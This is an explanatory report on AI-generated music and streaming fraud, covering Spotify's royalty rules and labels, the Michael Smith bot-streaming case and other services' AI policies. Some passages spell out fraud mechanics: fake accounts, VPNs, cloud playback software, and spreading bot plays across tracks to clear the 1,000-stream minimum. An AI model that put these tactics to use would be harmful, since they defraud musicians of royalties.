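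Tracks with fewer than 1,000 annual streams account for about 0.5% of streams, and Spotify gives their share of royalties to the tracks that qualify. Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* puts that share at about $50 million, based on a payout of more than $10 billion in 2024. The company argues that most of this money never reached musicians anyway, because these tracks earned an average of two or three cents a month and distributors usually require a balance of $2 to $50 before a withdrawal.

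Spotify's minimum stream count for royalties makes bulk uploading less profitable. Someone with 6,000 tracks that each get 900 plays a year now earns nothing from those 5.4 million streams. Before the minimum, they would have earned €21,600 at €0.004 per stream, a rate used by the distributor iMusician.

A spammer with bots can get around this by concentrating the plays on fewer tracks. The same 5.4 million streams on 3,000 tracks would give each track 1,800, enough streams to qualify. If miz is right about the listener minimum, 50 bot accounts would meet it, although 1,800 plays from 50 accounts might look suspicious.

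Honest musicians with small audiences also lose money under the 1,000-play rule. iMusician gives the example of a beginner who misses out on about €4 because their first song gets only 980 streams. It objects that the rule in effect moves money from small artists to larger ones. Most human-made tracks in the University of Chicago study had fewer than 1,000 plays, so the rule affects many of them, though the loss per track is very small.

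### Penalties for artificial streaming

Spotify withholds royalties on artificial plays, sends labels and distributors a monthly report of confirmed cases, and charges them for each track with a very high rate of artificial streams, according to its *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams*.

The distributor FUGA says the charge is €10 per track per month, and TuneCore also describes a €10 fee per track. Spotify's help page doesn't define a "very high" rate of artificial streaming, but according to *Spotify Penalties*, a guide by the small distributor Sepulchral Silence, the charge applies when more than 90% of a track's streams are artificial. Distributors can pass the charge on to the uploader.

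At €0.004 per stream, a track earns €10 from 2,500 genuine plays. At a charge of €10 per track, someone caught using bots on 2,000 tracks in one month would owe the distributor €20,000. If the uploader disappears, the distributor has to pay the charge itself, so it has a reason to check its customers more carefully.

The charge can also fall on musicians who never paid for streams. On its help site, TuneCore tells these musicians that a penalty notice means Spotify's fraud team found a high number of artificial plays. Spotify advises musicians who believe their streams were genuine to send their distributor details of how they promoted the song.

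If Sepulchral Silence's account is correct, the 90% threshold protects established musicians better than beginners. Bots would have to play a song with 5,000 genuine streams in a month more than 45,000 times to trigger the charge, but a song with 50 only about 450 times.

### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, used bots to collect millions of dollars in royalties between 2017 and 2024. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes his methods.

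Smith bought thousands of email addresses and used them to open accounts under invented names on services including Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. He paid people in the United States and abroad to enter the account details. He usually bought family plans, which cost less per person, and paid with debit cards. He told the card company that the invented names belonged to his employees. He then used software on rented cloud computers to play his songs continuously, and virtual private networks to hide that he was running all the accounts from his home.

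Compton (2026) reports in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* that the man used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that he had as many as 10,000 active accounts, but said only that "over a thousand" were streaming simultaneously.

In October 2017, Smith emailed himself a calculation of what the bots could earn. He had 1,040 accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 streams. He expected to earn half a cent per stream, or $3,307 a day and $1.2 million a year.

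He needed a huge number of songs because a billion plays of one song would attract attention, but the same number spread over tens of thousands of songs might escape detection. In December 2018 he wrote to two associates, "We need to get a TON of songs fast". He had already used a music publicist's catalogue and tried to sell fake streams to other musicians, but neither had given him enough songs.

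The chief executive of an AI music company solved this problem for Smith. Under a contract signed in February 2019, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month in return for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue. The executive told Smith that the product wasn't music but "instant music". Smith gave the songs and artists randomly generated names, such as "Zygotic Washstands" for a song and "Calorie Event" for an artist.

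By June 2019 he was making about $110,000 a month. In one month of 2023, his bots produced 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That is about 2.7 million a day, four times the daily number in his 2017 email. In February 2024 he boasted of more than four billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which is about 0.3 cents per stream.

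Companies had suspected him almost from the start. One distributor warned him about a song in March 2018. That October, after several services reported abuse, it told him it planned to withdraw all his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud in March 2019. He denied everything and demanded proof. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that collects digital royalties for songwriters in the United States, stopped paying him in spring 2023. His representatives told the collective that he had written all the music himself.

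Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026. The indictment had alleged gains of more than $10 million, but the plea agreement required him to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to The Music Network. The charge carried a maximum of five years in prison. Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months on 6 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

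Prosecutors had asked for closer to four years. This was the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States, although Denmark had already prosecuted one, according to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026). The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group that Spotify helped found, had told the court that people commit this kind of fraud partly because they see little legal risk.

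Smith's lawyers argued that he had barely affected other artists, which is probably true for any one musician. The forfeited sum averages about $1.2 million a year over seven years. Even if all of it had come from Spotify, that would be about 0.01% of what the company paid out in 2025, or roughly a dollar a year for a musician earning $10,000. Smith also spent $1.3 million of his royalties funding debit cards for the bot accounts, so some of the money went back into the royalty pools. But the total was still millions of dollars, and many smaller schemes could together cost musicians far more.

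Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum would have made Smith's method harder to use. If he had 200,000 songs, four billion streams over five years would average 4,000 per song per year. Divided equally among four services, that is 1,000 on each, exactly the minimum. To be sure of payment, he would have had to play each song more often, which he was trying to avoid.

### Bots and real listeners

Other artists lose royalties when Spotify recommends slop or spam to real people and they play it instead of something else. Withholding those tracks from recommendations helps prevent this loss, but it wouldn't have stopped Smith's bots.

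In the earlier example, AI-generated tracks had 30 million genuine streams. If a third of those came from recommendations, and the service recommended human-made music in place of all the AI-generated tracks, about 10 million streams, worth roughly $100,000, would move to other musicians. Excluding the fraudulent streams was worth $1.7 million, about 17 times as much.

Withholding tracks from recommendations would matter more on a service with less fraud. If all 200 million streams of the AI-generated tracks were genuine and a third came from recommendations, withholding the tracks would move about $667,000 in royalties to other artists. Spotify may be somewhere between these two cases, but nobody outside the company can tell where without knowing its fraud rate.

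The two losses also differ in who is at fault. Someone who uses bots takes money for listening that never happened. When a person plays a generated song and likes it, the uploader has won that listener in competition with other artists, even if the song took two minutes to make. Spotify said in September 2025 that it paid royalties based on listener engagement. By that standard, the uploader is entitled to the money unless they used spam tactics to get the plays.

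### How much money is involved

SoullessMusic, a public database of suspected AI artists, estimates that the artists it tracks earn a total of $5.7 million a year, 404 Media reported. The most popular one earns $1.5 million of this.

The estimate is weak, partly because SoullessMusic works from public streaming data and has to assume how much each stream pays, although the rate varies by country. It can also mistake human musicians for AI. If the top artist alone were human, the total would fall by a quarter. But the database covers only a small number of AI artists, so the true total could be much higher.

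Two other estimates are similar in size. SlopTracker estimates that AI music on Spotify's own editorial playlists is "draining" $0.1188 per second from real artists, or about $3.7 million a year. The University of Chicago researchers estimate that each hit earns around $200 a year. At that rate, the 8,475 AI-generated hits in their last month of data would together earn at least $1.7 million a year if they stayed that popular. These figures overlap, so they can't be added together.

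Spotify paid out a record $11 billion in 2025, according to Digimuziek's *20 jaar Spotify* (2026). This total includes songwriters' royalties, so the comparison is rough.

| Estimate | Amount per year | Share of $11 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated hits in the Chicago study | At least $1.7 million | 0.02% |
| SlopTracker, in 404 Media | $3.7 million | 0.03% |
| SoullessMusic, in 404 Media | $5.7 million | 0.05% |
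| Deezer's rates applied to Spotify, without the fraudulent 85% | $17–51 million | 0.15–0.46% |
| Deezer's rates applied to Spotify, if every stream counted | $110–330 million | 1–3% |

The first three estimates support the view that dilution is small. If the $5.7 million went to other musicians in proportion to their streams, someone earning $10,000 a year from Spotify would gain about $5. Deezer's figures also suggest that more uploads don't necessarily lead to more listening. Deezer was receiving about 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day early in 2026 and nearly 90,000 by October, but it gave their share of streams as 1–3% both times. That range is wide enough that the share could have doubled and still fallen within it.

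AI-generated music's share of streams has clearly grown over a longer period. In November 2025 it was about 0.5%, with up to 70% of those streams fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. If 70% were fraudulent, genuine plays made up 0.15% of all streams. If 85% are fraudulent now, the genuine share is between 0.15% and 0.45%. People may be listening to three times as much AI-generated music as before, or bots may account for nearly all the growth.

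There is some evidence that real people listen to AI-generated music. According to Deezer, more than 53,000 people switched to it from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. A small share of AI-generated tracks could produce that figure. If everyone had 500 saved songs and the AI-generated ones were scattered at random, about one in 600 songs would be enough.

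Wendel reports that CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimate that nearly 25% of creators' revenue, as much as €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. The forecast covers AI's effect on music creators as a whole, not just royalties lost to spam, so it can't be compared directly with the other estimates. Deezer took part in the study.

Even a small average loss could be serious for musicians in a few genres. Undetected bots reduce everyone's royalties in a market by the same percentage, but a generated track with real listeners mostly draws them from similar music. Suppose AI-generated tracks get 0.3% of all genuine listening, all of it to sleep music, which makes up 3% of the total. They would then account for a tenth of all sleep music listening, and a pianist who records sleep music could lose far more than 0.3% of their royalties.

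## Which AI-made music Spotify still allows and how it labels it

Spotify doesn't ban AI-generated music. Someone can make a whole album with Suno, release it through a distributor and earn royalties on the same terms as a human band, as long as they don't use spam tactics or impersonate another artist.

In September 2025, Spotify said its impersonation rule would allow a song that imitates an artist's voice only if that artist had authorised it, whether or not the uploader used AI. The rule therefore allows AI-generated songs in invented voices.

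In 2026 Spotify introduced four features that tell listeners more about who made a song or help musicians protect their profiles. None of them labels a whole track as AI-generated.

| Feature | What it shows or does | Who supplies the information | Effect on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified by Spotify | Shows that a real artist is behind a profile | Spotify, after a review | No stated rule |
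| AI Credits | Shows that AI generated a particular part of a song | The artist, through a distributor | None, according to Spotify |
| AI Persona | Shows that an artist's public identity appears to be AI-generated | The artist or Spotify's reviewers | Excluded by default |
| Artist Profile Protection | Lets artists approve releases before they appear under their name | The artist | Spotify doesn't recommend releases the artist declines to that artist's listeners |

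### Verified by Spotify

A green tick on a profile means Spotify has reviewed it and concluded that the artist is a real human. Spotify introduced the badge in April 2026. According to the website The Slop, to get it artists need a lasting audience, a record of following Spotify's rules, and signs of a real career such as concert dates, merchandise or linked social media accounts.

Spotify said in August that it had verified hundreds of thousands of profiles, most of them belonging to independent artists, and that these represented over 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for. The figure excludes newcomers whom nobody searches for, and they may not qualify for a badge until they have built an audience. The lack of a badge is therefore poor evidence that an artist is AI-generated.

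Spotify's verification badge applies to the artist, not to individual songs, although CBS News' *Spotify's new badge identifies human artists, as AI music floods in* describes it as showing whether a person or AI created a song. Houghton reports that musicians who use AI can stay verified if they present themselves authentically. A verified singer could therefore release a song with an AI-generated backing track and keep her badge.

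### AI Credits

AI Credits describe the music itself. Spotify launched them in beta on 16 April 2026, with DistroKid as the first distributor, according to We Rave You's *Spotify is now showing AI credits in song info* (2026). Distributors send the credits in the same format they already use for songwriters' and producers' names, which comes from DDEX, the music industry's standards body.

Each credit applies to one role, such as lyricist, vocalist, instrumentalist or producer. Spotify tells distributors they can send a credit for any role that was fully AI-generated. A singer who records over an AI-generated backing track would credit AI for the instruments and herself for the vocals. If a person and AI both contributed to the same role, Spotify tells artists to credit them separately.

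Some uses of AI don't need a credit. DistroKid tells its customers to disclose AI-generated audio, lyrics, melodies and arrangements, but not pitch correction or AI-assisted mixing and mastering.

Listeners can see the credits only in the mobile app, by opening a song's credits or scrolling down while it plays. Disclosure is optional, only some distributors offer it, and distributors don't have to add credits to older releases. Spotify warns in *AI Credits*, a help page for listeners, that a song without AI credits may still have been made with AI.

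Spotify says artists submit tens of thousands of AI credits a day, but this doesn't show how many AI-generated songs carry them. A fully generated song could have four credits, for its lyrics, vocals, instruments and production, so 40,000 credits might come from 10,000 songs. If Spotify receives 100,000 songs a day and 40% are AI-generated, as in the University of Chicago study's data for one week of November 2025, those 10,000 would be a quarter of the AI-generated songs. The share could be lower because some credits belong to AI-assisted songs.

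### AI Persona

On its help page for artists, Spotify applies the term AI Persona to any act that presents itself to the public as a "photorealistic human" created with AI. Spotify's reviewers consider the name and images on a profile, not how the music was made.

Artists have been able to declare themselves AI Personas since 11 August 2026, and Spotify planned to start showing the badges in mid-September. A profile gets the label "AI Persona" if the artist declared it and "Likely AI Persona" if Spotify's reviewers made that judgment. The badge also appears beside the artist's name in search results and playlists.

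Spotify is starting with artists whose audiences exceed thresholds it hasn't published. It says these artists account for the vast majority of the profiles people visit, and that limiting the number lets its reviewers work thoroughly. But someone who spreads generated songs across 100 invented singers may keep them all below the thresholds. Spotify also plans to let listeners report profiles, which could help it find some of these singers.

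Artists who receive the "Likely AI Persona" label can confirm it or appeal. Confirming it removes the word "Likely" but doesn't restore their music to recommendations. If an artist later changes the name, picture or biography, Spotify may review the profile again. Artists who declared themselves AI Personas can't remove the badge themselves and have to ask Spotify to do it.

By default, Spotify keeps AI Personas off its editorial playlists and out of personal recommendations, unless a listener shows deliberate interest, for example by following one. The company hasn't made clear whether someone who follows one invented singer will get only her new songs or also songs by other AI Personas.

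The exclusion gives people behind invented singers a reason not to disclose that the singers are invented. A singer loses recommendations immediately after disclosure, but otherwise only if Spotify's reviewers identify the singer as invented. The only stated advantage of disclosing is that listeners can see it was voluntary. Spotify seems to have expected this problem, since it said it wouldn't rely on self-disclosure alone.

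### One album under three identities

Imagine that three people release the same album, made entirely with Suno, and that none of them uses spam tactics.

The first person invents a soul singer and gives her a lifelike generated portrait. The singer fits the definition of an AI Persona, so once her creator declares her as one or Spotify's reviewers label her as one, Spotify stops recommending the album to most listeners. Spotify would do the same if human musicians had played and sung all the music, because the rule concerns the singer's identity. The Velvet Sundown also fits the definition because its creators published generated photographs of musicians who didn't exist.

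Another person releases the album under a made-up name with a picture of a misty lake. The profile shows no photorealistic human, so the AI Persona rule doesn't apply. The profile would probably fail the review for a Verified badge, but Spotify doesn't require verification to recommend music, so its software can recommend the album unless it classes the tracks as slop or spam. If the uploader leaves out the AI credits, listeners see no sign that the music is AI-generated.

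The last is a retired teacher who uses her own name and photograph. She isn't an AI Persona either, and Spotify can recommend her album. It is less clear whether she could get a Verified badge. The Slop quotes Spotify as excluding profiles that "primarily represent AI-generated or AI-persona artists". The teacher is a real person, but AI generated everything listeners hear. Houghton says verification is open to people who use AI as a tool in their creative work, which may or may not include someone who generates every song.

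The lake profile is the easiest to abuse, because a spammer can avoid the AI Persona label by replacing an invented face with a landscape. Such a profile wouldn't stand out among sleep music and other background music, which often has no visible performer. Spotify would then have to rely on its slop and spam filter, which uses other signals.

### Artist Profile Protection

Artist Profile Protection, which Spotify released in beta in March 2026, deals with music that someone delivers to another artist's profile. It lets artists review releases that list them as a performer and approve or decline each one. According to GB News' *Spotify unleashes new feature to tackle surge of AI-generated music*, only approved releases appear on the artist's profile, count towards their statistics and reach their listeners through recommendations. The feature covers releases from most distributors and labels.

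The feature could have stopped "Silkymoon Light" from appearing on Volcano Choir's profile in 2025. Justin Vernon or his label would have seen the song before it came out and could have declined it without proving that it was AI-generated. The feature works equally well against a human-made song that a distributor sends to the wrong profile by mistake.

The feature can't stop someone from opening a new profile under a similar name, and someone else has to check new releases for a musician who has died. McNeal reports that Spotify plans to offer the feature to all artists by the end of 2026.

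### From equal treatment to favouring human artists

In August 2025, Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* noted that Spotify wasn't labelling AI-generated content, although YouTube, Meta and TikTok were. A month later, Spotify announced support for AI credits but said it treated all music equally, whatever tools people used to make it. Hot Press' *Spotify announces new policies embracing AI use in music* quotes Hellman as saying, "We're not here to punish artists for using AI authentically and responsibly."

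Spotify repeated this position in January 2026, when subscribers complained about AI-generated songs in their recommendations. It said that it "does not promote or penalise tracks created using AI tools" (Bennett, 2026, *Spotify won't penalise AI songs as they take over playlists*). In late April, a spokesperson was still saying that Spotify's priority was to stop harmful uses of AI "rather than trying to filter music based on how it was made".

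By August, Spotify had changed its emphasis, saying its programming was "focused on elevating music from authentic artists building careers in music". Paul reported that in the October post, Spotify wrote about recommending "more music made by authentic, human artists".

The new policy doesn't strictly contradict the old one. A human artist who uses AI can still be authentic by Spotify's definition, and an AI Persona loses recommendations because of the persona its profile presents, not because its songs were made with AI. Houghton says Spotify still pays the standard royalty rate for legitimate streams of AI-generated tracks.

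But much of the music on AI Persona profiles is probably AI-generated too, as Carman (2026) points out in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*. When Spotify excludes those profiles, it also excludes many generated songs, including some that listeners might have liked. Spotify would find it hard to repeat its January statement today without adding an exception.

Houghton writes that Spotify excludes fully synthetic tracks from editorial playlists. The published AI Persona rule is narrower. It would exclude the invented singer's album but not the retired teacher's, even though the recordings are identical.

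### Whether Spotify should label AI-generated songs

Critics want Spotify to identify AI-generated songs itself and let listeners hide them. Cedrik Sixtus, a software developer in Leipzig, became so frustrated in 2025 that he built his own tool to filter them out. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported that his Spotify AI Blocker filtered out more than 4,700 suspected AI artists and that hundreds of people had downloaded it. Sixtus compiles his list of artists partly from signs such as frequent releases and AI-style cover art, so it may include some human musicians. He warns that using the tool may break Spotify's terms of service.

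Critics mainly object that AI Credits are voluntary. Musicians who fear the stigma of AI can leave them out, and someone passing off generated songs as their own has a strong reason to. If Spotify offered a switch to hide songs with AI credits, it would hide only the work of musicians who disclosed their use of AI. A useful switch would need another source of information, such as AI detectors.

Spotify responds that AI use is a spectrum. Maya Ackerman, a computer scientist at Santa Clara University who runs a company that makes an AI lyrics tool, told MyJoyOnline that labels are straightforward for tools that turn a prompt into a finished song. But other tools help with only parts of a song, and even Suno users may write their own lyrics or spend hours refining a song, so it isn't obvious how much AI a song must contain before it deserves a label.

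David Hoffman, a Duke University professor who studies how AI music affects artists' livelihoods, thinks the industry uses this difficulty as an excuse. He summarises its message as "we can't draw the line, and therefore we shouldn't do anything". He would start by labelling fully AI-generated tracks and then see how large the remaining problem is.

Hoffman's proposal avoids most of the argument about the spectrum of AI use, since a song generated entirely from a prompt is at one end. But Spotify would still have to identify those songs. Detectors can mistake a human singer with a generated backing track for a fully generated song, and they sometimes flag music made without AI. Spotify would then wrongly tell listeners that a musician hadn't made her own work.

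This is a good reason for caution, but Spotify already uses detectors, along with other signals, to decide which tracks not to recommend. A musician may never learn that Spotify has stopped recommending her song, but she can see a wrong label and challenge it. If the detectors are good enough to help decide what to recommend, Spotify could also use them to label songs, with a stricter threshold and a right of appeal.

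Spotify argues that identity is easier to judge. Complete Music Update explains that labelling personas means the company doesn't have to separate AI-generated tracks from AI-assisted ones. Identity is easier to judge for an invented singer with no life outside Spotify, but other cases are borderline. A shy songwriter might use a generated portrait of a stranger, or a real singer might use AI to make herself look 20 years younger. Spotify's reviewers would have to decide whether these photorealistic generated images still represent the real people behind them.

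The AI Persona label also indicates only whether the person in the picture exists, which isn't what Sixtus and other listeners are asking. Someone who doesn't want to hear generated music would need to know about the lake profile and the retired teacher too.

Some critics suspect that money explains Spotify's reluctance. Hoffman told MyJoyOnline that detection would add costs and that AI music might be cheaper for Spotify to offer. The added cost is plausible, but under the royalty pool, replacing a human-made song with a generated one changes who gets the money, not how much Spotify pays. Spotify could save money only by agreeing to special terms for particular tracks. People have accused it of promoting cheaper music on background playlists, which it denies.

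### Spotify's own AI cover and remix tool

Spotify keeps AI-generated slop out of recommendations, but it is also preparing to sell subscribers an AI tool for making covers and remixes. ROMBO Magazine calls the company's record on AI "uneven" for reasons like this.

The tool grew out of a plan to develop AI products with Sony, Universal, Warner, the independent labels' agency Merlin and the music company Believe. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to develop ‘artist-first’ AI music products*, Spotify promised that artists and rights holders could choose whether and how to take part. It has since signed licences with Universal, with the publisher Kobalt in August 2026, and with Believe and its distributor TuneCore. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) reported the Believe and TuneCore licence on 20 October, the day Spotify published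 its figures on slop and spam.

Spotify needs several licences because a recording and the song behind it have separate owners. Universal's agreement covers its recordings and its songs. Kobalt is a publisher that represents songwriters, so its agreement doesn't give Spotify the right to remix a recording that belongs to a label. EconoTimes' *Spotify Weighs a $4-to-$5 Monthly Fee for AI Remix Tool, FT Reports* (2026) says talks with Sony and Warner were continuing at the end of October.

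Spotify has confirmed that the tool will be a paid extra for Premium subscribers but has not confirmed its price or launch date. The Financial Times reported that the company was considering charging $4 to $5 a month and, according to TechSpot's *Spotify plans to let users remix artists' songs using AI next year* (2026), aimed to launch in the first quarter of 2027. If 1% of Spotify's 293 million subscribers paid $5 a month, the tool would bring in about $176 million a year before payments to rights holders.

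This tool differs from the music Spotify is trying to suppress because the artists and songwriters have agreed to take part and receive a share of the money. Tatiana Cirisano of the research company Midia says in WNYC's *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?* that the tool continues a long trend towards fans taking a more active part in music. Midia has studied that trend for more than ten years.

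But consent doesn't limit how many covers people make or ensure that they're good. If the same 1% of subscribers each made one cover a month, they would produce about 96,000 a day, nearly as many tracks as Spotify now receives from all its distributors. Many would probably be low-effort, and all would involve generative AI. When Spotify announced the Universal and Kobalt licences, it didn't say whether other listeners could play these covers, whether it would recommend them, or how it would label them.

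## How other streaming services treat AI-generated music

A streaming service can act against AI-generated music in five main ways. The mildest is to label the tracks. The service can also let listeners hide them, leave them out of recommendations, refuse to pay royalties on them or, most strictly, refuse to accept them.

Deezer doesn't recommend AI-generated tracks but still pays for genuine streams of them. Tidal takes the stricter measure of paying nothing for such tracks, but its policy doesn't mention recommendations.

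The table runs from the mildest treatment to the strictest, with Spotify at the end for comparison.

| Service | Treatment | Tracks affected | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Music | Label; a filter is in development | Songs made "primarily" by generative AI | 14 October 2026 |
| Apple Music | Compulsory tags; a visible label is due later in 2026 | Music with "a material portion" made by AI | 20 August 2026 |
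| Amazon Music | Compulsory tags, according to Houghton | Not specified | 20 October 2026 |
| Deezer | Label and no recommendations; a switch to hide the tracks is due by the end of 2026 | Fully AI-generated tracks | 13 October 2026 |
| Tidal | Label and no royalties | Wholly AI-generated tracks | Announced 29 June 2026, in force since 15 July |
| Bandcamp | Ban | Tracks made "entirely or mainly by AI" | In force by March 2026 |
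| Spotify | No recommendations | Slop, spam and AI Personas, however the music was made | 20 October 2026 |

### Labels on YouTube Music, Apple Music and Amazon Music

YouTube Music began labelling AI-generated songs six days before Spotify's October announcement. According to McNeal's *Hate AI songs?* (2026), a song gets a label if, for example, an artist used AI to create its composition and vocals. The label appears on the player page, and listeners can tap it for more information. YouTube also plans to add the labels to its main app. ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026) reports that a planned filter would let listeners remove AI-generated music entirely.

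YouTube already requires creators to disclose realistic AI content in videos. YouTube (2026) said that from May it would also label a video automatically if its software found significant photorealistic AI use that the creator hadn't disclosed. Creators who disagree can change the disclosure themselves unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or the file's metadata records that AI generated it entirely. This makes false positives easy to correct, but it also lets someone passing off AI content as real remove a correct label. YouTube Music would have the same weakness if it let uploaders change its labels.

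In March 2026, Apple Music introduced AI transparency tags, which labels and distributors use to report that AI generated a substantial part of a recording, composition, cover image or video. Apple compared the tags to "genres, credits, and other metadata", according to AppleInsider. They were optional at first. Anthony (2026) objected in *Apple's New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse* that Apple took a missing tag to mean that nobody had used AI. A track whose distributor had never asked about AI therefore looked the same as one whose distributor had checked and found none.

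In August, Apple told its partners that the tags were now compulsory. Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*, reports that listeners will see "Made With AI" on tagged content later in the year. Belfiore (2026) writes in *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés* that Apple also has a tool for checking the tags. Apple probably had some form of detection already, since it said that more than a third of monthly uploads were fully AI-generated, and optional tags alone would be unlikely to reveal that.

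Apple's "Made With AI" label will cover artwork and videos as well as music. A band that plays all its own music but uses an AI-generated cover image could therefore get the label, and listeners may misunderstand it unless Apple shows which part AI made.

Gadget Hacks suggests that Apple could later use the tags to demote AI-generated music or exclude it from the royalty pool. That would give uploaders a financial reason to leave the tags out, so Apple would have to rely more on its checking tool.

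Amazon Music's rules are less clear. Houghton writes that both Apple and Amazon require strict metadata tags and legal proof that the owners of any training data consented. He cites no document for this, and the other accounts of Apple's rules mention only tags, so his description may be wrong for Amazon too.

### Deezer's exclusion from recommendations

Deezer has used its own software to detect AI-generated tracks since the start of 2025 and began labelling them that June. It excludes them from its editorial playlists and algorithmic recommendations, but listeners can still find them through search.

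The switch Deezer announced in October 2026 will remove AI-generated tracks and albums, along with "the related artists", from search results too. Houghton describes it as if it already existed, but Wendel says only that it will be available before the end of the year. In the Ipsos survey Deezer commissioned in 2025, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music.

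Deezer hasn't explained how many AI-generated tracks an artist needs before the switch hides the artist as well. If one is enough, a single false positive could hide a human musician from search for everyone who uses the switch.

Deezer says it detected and withheld more than 42 million AI-generated tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Its daily upload figures give only about 34 million for that period, even on a deliberately high estimate. Deezer probably found the rest in its older music, or its detector later caught tracks it had missed at upload. AI-generated tracks could therefore make up more of Spotify's 50 million withheld tracks than Deezer's daily figures suggest, although Spotify doesn't withhold all AI-generated tracks.

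### Tidal's refusal to pay

Tidal refuses to pay royalties for AI-generated music because it wants the money to go to original works that people have "directly produced, written, and performed", according to a company announcement quoted in 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*. The rule also covers music that people upload directly to Tidal, and they can't sell wholly AI-generated uploads to fans. Tidal may remove AI-generated music that impersonates an artist or is used for fraud.

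For now, Tidal acts only on wholly AI-generated music. Its *AI Policy* explains that detectors have limits and that the company wants to avoid false positives, but that it will extend the rule to "substantially AI-generated" music as detectors improve. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* quotes the company as calling the policy "a living document". Musicians who think Tidal has made a mistake can contact its support staff, who may consider information about how the track was made.

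Refusing payment would defeat a scheme like Michael Smith's even if Tidal never noticed the bots, provided it recognised the songs as AI-generated. It would also stop payments for legitimate streams of AI-generated tracks. In the earlier example of a $100 million royalty pool, these tracks still earned about $305,000 after the service excluded their fraudulent streams. Under Tidal's rule they would earn nothing, and other artists could share that money.

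Tidal's rule also costs a human musician more if her song is wrongly flagged, because she would lose everything the song earns there, while on Deezer she would still earn royalties from her existing fans.

### Bandcamp's ban

Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, bans AI-generated tracks. In *Uploading AI-generated music to streaming platforms in 2026*, Wieduwilt (2026) compares Bandcamp's rules with those of Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer, Qobuz and SoundCloud, and says every major platform has a different policy.

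Bandcamp's business depends on sales, so bots threaten it less than they threaten a service that divides a royalty pool by streams. Its ban on AI-generated music mainly serves fans who want their money to go to human musicians. The ban also shuts out people who are open about using an AI generator and have found willing buyers.

### Judging the music or the uploader

Deezer and Tidal base their rules on how a track was made. Spotify mainly considers how the uploader behaves, how listeners react and whether the artist's public identity appears to be AI-generated.

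A retired teacher who carefully made an album with Suno would do best on Spotify, which could recommend her music and pay her for it. Deezer would label the album and withhold it from recommendations, and Tidal would label it and pay her nothing. But if someone uploaded a ten-minute recording of real rain under 50 titles, the uploads would fall under Spotify's spam rules but not Deezer's or Tidal's AI rules. Deezer would still refuse to pay for any plays it identified as fraudulent.

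Deezer's approach suits listeners who want to avoid AI-generated music, whatever its quality. It is unfair to people who make such music for an audience that likes it. It can also harm musicians who have never used AI, if detectors mistakenly flag their work.

Spotify treats careful users of AI better, but it gives listeners no reliable way to avoid AI-generated music. Its mistakes are more likely to affect musicians who release a lot of music or whose songs many people skip. These musicians may also find the decision harder to dispute, because Spotify has published no test for slop and they therefore can't prove that a song isn't slop. On Tidal, a musician can offer evidence of how she recorded a song.

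A service that relies on disclosure avoids both kinds of mistake but puts honest uploaders at a disadvantage, because it labels their songs and not identical ones from dishonest uploaders.

### The industry's two labels

On 10 July 2026, record companies' trade bodies proposed a common set of labels for music made with generative AI. The leading ones were IFPI, which represents the recording industry worldwide, and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA). The Grammys, independent record companies' associations and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA supported the plan. The labels are voluntary, and IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) said only that they would be available "in the near future".

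A recording counts as "AI-Generated" if AI made all or most of its creative elements. Smithsonian Magazine gives AI-generated lead vocals and key instrumental performances as examples. An "AI-Assisted" recording is mostly human work, including the lead vocal and main instruments, but uses generative AI for some expressive elements. The suggested icons are "AI" for the first label and "ai" for the second, a difference listeners could easily miss on a phone.

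The industry and the streaming services define AI-generated music differently. If a singer records over an AI-generated backing track, she can't use the industry's "AI-Assisted" label because the main instruments are AI-generated, and her song would apparently count as "AI-Generated". Tidal would still pay her because the song isn't wholly AI-generated, unless its detector misclassified the song. Apple would require a tag if the backing track was a material portion of the recording, which it almost certainly would be.

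The industry labels cover only recordings, not lyrics or compositions, so a band doesn't need a label to perform a song whose words and melody came entirely from a chatbot. Apple has a separate tag for compositions, and Spotify lets musicians credit AI for the lyrics. The same song could therefore have an AI label on one service and none on another, even if everyone followed the rules.

Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026) reports a mixed reception for the labeling standard. The standard's basic weakness is that it is voluntary, as are Spotify's AI Credits.

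### Checks by distributors

If a distributor refuses a track, the track doesn't reach any of the services that distributor supplies. But nine of the 11 distributors in the University of Chicago test approved every AI-generated song they received. Distributors also let through many songs that impersonate artists. By March 2026, Sony Music had asked streaming services to take down more than 135,000 songs that fraudsters had made with AI to impersonate its artists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*.

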